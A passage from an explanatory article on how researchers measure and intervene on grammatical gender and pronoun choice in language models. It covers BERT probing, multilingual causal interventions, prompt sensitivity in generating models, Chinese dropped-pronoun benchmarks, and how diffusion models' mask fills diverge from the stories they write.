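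Removing gender can also remove other information. In the same Spanish biographies, it lowered the accuracy of predicting the person's job from 57.8% to 51.8%. If BERT then changed its pronoun, the lost job information could be the cause. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) tests removal methods for both kinds of failure, using English sentences in which BERT has to choose a singular or plural verb. A good method should remove the subject's grammatical number but preserve that of another noun next to the mask. The equivalent for gender would be to remove María's gender while preserving José's.

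A change after the intervention is also stronger evidence than no change. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) finds strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of the subject's number to fill in a masked verb. But it notes that this method can never prove that BERT does not use a feature, because the method may have failed to find the relevant encoding.

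### Changing the gender instead of removing it

Replacing information tests a more specific prediction than removing it. If BERT uses María's gender, making her vector more like José's should make "él" more probable, whereas general damage to the vector should not favour either pronoun. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied this idea to English grammar by altering the information in BERT's vectors about where a relative clause begins and ends. The number of the masked verb changed as the grammar predicts.

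Amini and colleagues did something similar with Spanish gender, using a multilingual version of RoBERTa. They first measured how much its fills changed when they swapped the gender of a noun in the sentence. Then they left the sentence alone and shifted the vector at the mask by the average difference between masculine and feminine versions. This shift reduced the difference from the swapped sentence's fills by 86% for masked articles, 61% for adjectives and 59% for the nouns themselves.

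This is good evidence that a gender direction in the vectors affects the model's Spanish fills. But it concerns agreement within one phrase, where "la" and "programadora" are adjacent. A dropped subject may be a sentence or more away from the last word that shows the person's gender.

The most recent evidence on pronouns comes from *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, which Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues published in August 2026. Its part on pronoun gender covers 13 languages, with pairs such as "María corrió porque" and "Miguel corrió porque" (María or Miguel ran because), which should lead to "ella" and "él". For a given word and layer, let b be the vector from the sentence about María and s the vector from the one about Miguel. The intervention replaces b with:

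b′ = b + [(s − b) · a] a

Here a is a direction of length 1, and everything in b outside that direction stays the same. The researchers trained a so that the change would make the model predict "él". They then tested a on 100 new pairs in the same language and on pairs in the other languages.

Directions learned in one language also changed the pronoun in others, significantly more than in two control conditions. One control, similar to Hewitt and Liang's, paired the same beginnings with unrelated words such as "perro" (dog) and "dar" (give). The other tested the direction on different grammatical constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The intervention worked at the name in early layers, at the verb in middle layers, and at "because", the word just before the pronoun, in late layers.

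The four models are mGPT, tiny-aya-base and two sizes of Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Unlike BERT, they all predict text from left to right. The researchers trained the directions only on examples that the model already got right, so the results describe how correct choices arise and provide little evidence about errors. Each sentence has only one person, so a model could succeed by copying the gender of the only name. The researchers could check that their directions for number agreement also worked with new verbs, but they had no such check for gender because few languages offer an alternative to "he" and "she".

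These results differ from those of Gonen and colleagues, who could hardly remove Spanish gender with English directions, but the two experiments set different standards for success. Gonen and colleagues found that the strongest gender directions in multilingual BERT are similar across languages, while others are specific to each language. Altering one strong, shared direction may be enough to change a pronoun, but a researcher has to find all the gender directions to make gender undetectable.

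An intervention of this kind could also test whether BERT tracks the right person. In the earlier text, María wants to care for old people, José, named second, wants to build bridges, and the masked subject studies nursing. A researcher could change the gender component of María's vector in an early layer, before its information has spread to other words, and do the same to José's vector in a separate run. If BERT has linked the nursing student to María, the first change should raise the probability of "él" and the second should have little effect. If BERT only copies the gender of the nearest name, the second change should shift the prediction and the first should have little effect.

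## Does the method carry over to models that generate text?

Most current language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time, as Dieleman (2026) notes in *Continuous diffusion language models*. Such a model has no mask, and it cannot use the later words "estudió medicina" to predict the missing word in "María nació en Sevilla. MASK estudió medicina."

A stereotype about medicine therefore cannot influence the pronoun. But nothing in the input indicates that a subject is missing at that point, and a Spanish writer would probably continue with a verb. A left-to-right model would also have to choose the pronoun before reading any later clues. In the earlier example about the librarian, only the last words show that the person is a woman.

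A researcher can bring the later words back by inserting each pronoun and scoring the whole text. The probability of a text is the product of its next-word probabilities, so the comparison has two parts:

P(ella estudió medicina) / P(él estudió medicina) = [p(ella) / p(él)] × [p(estudió medicina | ella) / p(estudió medicina | él)]

The probability of the pronoun and the probability of the text after it can favour different genders. If the model gives "ella" (she) a probability of 0.02 and "él" (he) 0.01, the next-word comparison favours "ella" by 2 to 1. If it also gives "estudió medicina" (studied medicine) a probability of 0.001 after "ella" and 0.003 after "él", the comparison of whole texts favours "él" by 3 to 2.

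The other option is to give the model a prompt that shows the full sentence with a blank and tells it to choose "she" or "he". The model then processes the words on both sides of the blank before it answers, much as BERT does, but its answer can also depend on how the researcher words the prompt.

### Probabilities and chosen answers

*Agree to Disagree?* tests whether scoring texts and letting a model write give the same result. The researchers had six left-to-right models score English texts and then continue them, and checked each time whether the person got the right pronoun. The two methods conflicted in 20.2% of cases. The correlation between them was close to zero on one set of ready-made sentences, but between 0.40 and 0.76 when the researchers built the test sentences from the models' own output. Part of the conflict therefore probably comes from sentences that the models would rarely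 write.

The generated texts were also hard to score. A program took the first pronoun in each text, which sometimes referred to someone other than the intended person. Human annotators found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job. A model writing Spanish could avoid them even more easily, by leaving out the subject of the sentence.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied how the wording of a question affects the pronoun. They gave six models sentences such as "There is a person with long hair." and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as the next word. Some prompts added an instruction, some mentioned gender, and some did both, as in "Complete the following description while inferring the described person's gender". They measured the shift between two prompts as half the sum of the changes in the three shares:

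shift = ½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

If "he", "she" and "they" go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the shift is 0.3. For most of the models, the shift averaged about 0.5, and mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. The values for "they" consistently rose, while those for "he" fell.

Gao and Kreiss also had the models write out their answers ten times per prompt. The pattern was similar but the shifts were larger, probably because a written answer, like a rank, can switch completely after a small change in probability.

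Gao and Kreiss's comparison is incomplete because they left out settings in which more than 60% of the answers contained no pronoun, which removed two to five of the eleven settings for each model. Their printed multiple-choice prompts list "she" as an option when the prompt doesn't mention gender, but "they" when it does. If Gao and Kreiss used these lists unchanged, the options alone could have raised the share of "they" answers in the multiple-choice task, though not in the tasks without such lists.

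Gao and Kreiss found a similar sensitivity in an existing test of gender bias. Adding the words "Gender Bias Test:" to its prompts lowered one model's bias score from 0.85 to 0.24 and changed another's from 0.42 to −0.10, reversing the direction of the bias. They think associations in the training text are enough to explain such changes, without assuming that a model recognises a test. This sensitivity makes it difficult to study dropped subjects by asking a model to choose between "he" and "she", because the question already mentions gender.

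### An irrelevant sentence can change the pronoun

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and changed the text before it. They used 360 English sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." The blank refers to the customer, whose gender the sentence does not specify. Five models with 7.6 to 22 billion parameters had to choose "he" or "she", or whichever form of those pronouns fit the sentence.

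In some runs, the researchers first put the sentence "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." "She" refers to the technician, so the pronoun gives no information about the customer's gender. Other runs replaced "she" with "he" or used an unrelated sentence such as "The sky is blue."

An earlier "she" made the models more likely to choose "she" for the other person. The unrelated sentences generally had less effect. Without an added sentence, the choices of four models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. After a sentence with a pronoun, the correlation remained significant only for Llama 3.1 8B, and only when the pronoun was "he". Testing only single sentences would therefore have suggested that stereotypes guided most of these models, without showing that one added sentence could hide the pattern.

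The models may have misidentified whom the blank referred to. When Kumar and colleagues asked them to choose between the two people, the models were right between 45% and 74% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. If a model wrongly links the blank to the technician, the earlier "she" is relevant. Some of the apparent sensitivity to irrelevant context could therefore come from this mistake.

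Kumar and colleagues also report that in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the pronouns depended on each other in a way that simple repetition could not explain. This result is hard to check. Coding feminine as 1 and masculine as −1, let a and b be the average pronouns of the two sentences in one order, and c and d their averages in the other order. The formula in the appendix then amounts to:

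ΔC = |ab − cd| − (|a − c| + |b − d|)

A positive ΔC is supposed to show the deeper dependence, but ΔC can never be positive, because ab − cd equals a(b − d) + d(a − c) and none of the averages exceeds 1 in absolute value. The published percentages must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that used how often the two pronouns occurred together.

### Five tasks with real dropped pronouns

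The Chinese study by Li and colleagues, some of whose results appeared earlier, tests generating models on dropped pronouns without inserting anything. Its 172 documents contain 3,607 annotated gaps. The models had to do five things:

1. Identification: find the gaps.
2. Referentiality: decide whether a gap refers to anyone or anything in particular.
3. Referential type: decide whether the antecedent comes earlier, comes later, or is outside the text, as when the gap means the speaker.
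4. Resolution: identify the antecedent.
5. Translation: render the missing pronoun correctly in English.

The table shows three of the tasks. The resolution results are from the version in which the models answered an open question about a marked gap. All figures are percentages, with F1 for identification and accuracy for the rest.

| Model | Identification | Resolution | Translation, plain text | Translation, told to watch for gaps | Translation, gaps marked |
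|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 25 | 35 | 34 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 38 | 37 | 54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 28 | 40 | 40 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 26 | 44 | 47 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 32 | 38 | 40 | 63 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 30 | 29 | 38 | 50 | 78 |

With plain text, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.2 between identification and translation, compared with the 0.96 mentioned earlier for models told to watch for gaps. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at finding gaps and one of the worst at translating them until the prompt mentioned them. It seems to have had an ability it did not use by default, so its ordinary translations would have been a poor measure of that ability.

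Resolution correlates less strongly with translation, at about 0.6, and the same warning applies. The result also depends on how the question is asked. When the models chose antecedents from a list, their accuracy was 19% to 25% overall and only 4% to 6% on telephone calls. Li and colleagues found that the models tended to pick names and full noun phrases from the list, even when these referred to somebody else.

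### Models that generate by filling masks

Like BERT, some diffusion language models fill in masks. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) starts with the simplest kind, masked diffusion. The model begins with a text made up entirely of masks and fills them in over several steps, so its predictions can use words on both sides. Diffusion can be fast because the model fills many positions at once. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a diffusion model that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on a single graphics processor.

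Filling several masks at once can produce words that are inconsistent with each other, which cannot happen in a one-mask probe. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that a masked model treats the hidden words as independent of one another given the visible words. For example, both sentences in "MASK estudió medicina. MASK trabaja en Madrid." (MASK studied medicine. MASK works in Madrid.) might be about the same unnamed person. If each mask has a 50% chance of "ella" and a 50% chance of "él", separate draws will give that person two different genders half the time. A diffusion model can avoid this by filling one mask and then running again with that word visible.

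Even predictions for one mask at a time can contradict each other. For any two words A and B, the probability of both occurring can be calculated in two ways, which should agree:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

*CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy example in which the probability of the same pair of words is calculated in two ways. Both factors are 0.9 in the first calculation and 0.1 in the second, so the results are 0.81 and 0.01. No single joint distribution (a list of probabilities for all possible texts) fits these predictions.

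Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting probabilities. With two positions and a two-word vocabulary, there are four possible texts, and the probabilities of three determine the fourth. A left-to-right model gives exactly three probabilities, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model gives four, two for each position, and these can be inconsistent with one another. For L positions and V words, a masked model gives L × (V^L − V^(L−1)) probabilities, where V^L − 1 would be enough.

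Young and colleagues then measured the problem in RoBERTa with 7,431 sets of phrases such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". In a consistent model, seven of the eight relevant probabilities determine the eighth. RoBERTa's value for the eighth typically differed from the calculated one by a factor of about 2.2 or 2.3, depending on the model's size.

In an earlier example, replacing José with María multiplied the odds of "ella" against "él" by 13.5. In a consistent model, masking the name and replacing "él" with "ella" must multiply the odds of "María" against "José" by the same factor. In BERT the two factors may differ, so a researcher could get two different measurements of how strongly the model connects the name with the pronoun.

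### From fills to stories

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, tested whether a diffusion model's mask fills predict what it writes. They asked two models, LLaDA and Dream, for short English stories about people in 60 jobs. Before the models wrote anything, they ran each one once on a text of 96 masks. They added up the probabilities of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" over all positions to get the expected number of feminine pronouns. They did the same for masculine pronouns and calculated the feminine share from the two sums.

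They compared these shares with those in 120 stories for each of 60 prompts, generated one token at a time from the model's unaltered probabilities. One run of the model replaced 11,520 generation runs. The rank correlation was 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream. The average error was 4.9 percentage points, of which chance variation in the stories would account for 3.2. Filling the masks in two different orders gave nearly the same gender shares, so the inconsistencies that Young and colleagues found in RoBERTa did not appear.

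Hardly anyone would generate text with these settings, though, because they left stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters in most of LLaDA's stories. With the default method for choosing words, at settings that produce fluent English, the fills and the stories no longer agree. For a story about a manager, LLaDA's fills give a woman 66%, but only 21% of the stories have a female manager.

The default method repeats four steps:

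1. It draws a word for every masked position, according to the model's probabilities.
2. It scores each position by the probability of the word it drew.
3. It keeps the words with the highest scores, two at a time in these tests, and discards the rest.
4. It runs the model again with the kept words visible.

The second step puts the less probable pronoun at a disadvantage. Suppose the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40% at the position of the first pronoun, so that 1,000 draws produce 600 "he" and 400 "she". If the method keeps 23% of the "he" draws and 10% of the "she" draws, it keeps 138 and 40, and "she" makes up 22% of the draws it keeps. These two rates are invented, but Che and colleagues measured the same ratio, 2.3, for LLaDA and a ratio of about 50 for Dream. In one real step, a position that had drawn "She" ranked 25th of 28. It would have ranked third if the method had scored each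 position by its most probable word instead of the word drawn.

This rule favours the majority, so by itself it would have raised the manager's 66% feminine share. The majority must therefore have turned male before the pronoun was chosen. The method fills the positions where the model is most confident early, and the words it puts there tend to make a masculine pronoun more likely. Among prompts with a feminine share between 40% and 60%, the share at the pronoun's position fell by an average of 22 points before the first pronoun was filled in, compared with 4 points when positions were filled in random order.

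Che and colleagues checked this by stopping each story just before its first gendered word, then generating the rest in random order. The main character was male in 69% of the stories begun in order of confidence and 49% of those begun in random order.

A hypothetical calculation shows how 66% could become 21%:

| Stage | Share for a woman |
|---|---|
| Fully masked text | 66% |
| After the first words, if they lower the share by 22 points | 44% |
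| After the temperature setting, which squares the odds | 38% |
| After the rule for keeping words, which divides the odds by 2.3 | 21% |

(Temperature controls how strongly the method favours probable words. At the value used here, 0.5, it squares the odds.)

The manager is an extreme case. Over all the prompts, Che and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of women in the stories, s, and the share in the fills, b:

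log(s / (1 − s)) = −0.79 + 1.80 × log(b / (1 − b))

If the stories matched the fills, the curve would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, instead of −0.79 and 1.80. The slope of 1.80 means that the stories exaggerate whichever gender is ahead in the fills, and the intercept of −0.79 shifts the stories towards men. When women's share of the fills is 66%, the curve predicts about 60% women in the stories, far more than the 21% for the manager.

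The same fills can therefore lead to quite different stories. When LLaDA kept four words per step instead of one, the proportion of men in the evenly balanced prompts rose from 55% to 80%. To predict behaviour from fills, a researcher has to know the rule for keeping words, the order, the number of words per step and the temperature. Che and colleagues also restored the match by choosing the first pronoun before anything else, using the probabilities from the fully masked text, which lowered the slope of the curve from 1.80 to 1.04.

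*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) presents a fast method that avoids this problem. Its model draws several tokens in parallel but keeps the probabilities of an ordinary left-to-right model.

The distortion also matters less when the text already shows which pronoun to use. Che and colleagues gave the models texts that already used a pronoun for a person and asked for a continuation. The default method did not increase the number of wrong pronouns, because the right one was usually already the most probable. For the neopronoun "xe", LLaDA was wrong in 96% of its fills and 95% of its continuations. In a text about María, a model that already favoured "ella" should write it at least as often as its fills suggest. But these tests were all in English. A diffusion model writing Spanish could put "estudió" at the start of the sentence, leaving no position for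 a pronoun. María's gender would then show only in words such as "médica" (woman doctor).
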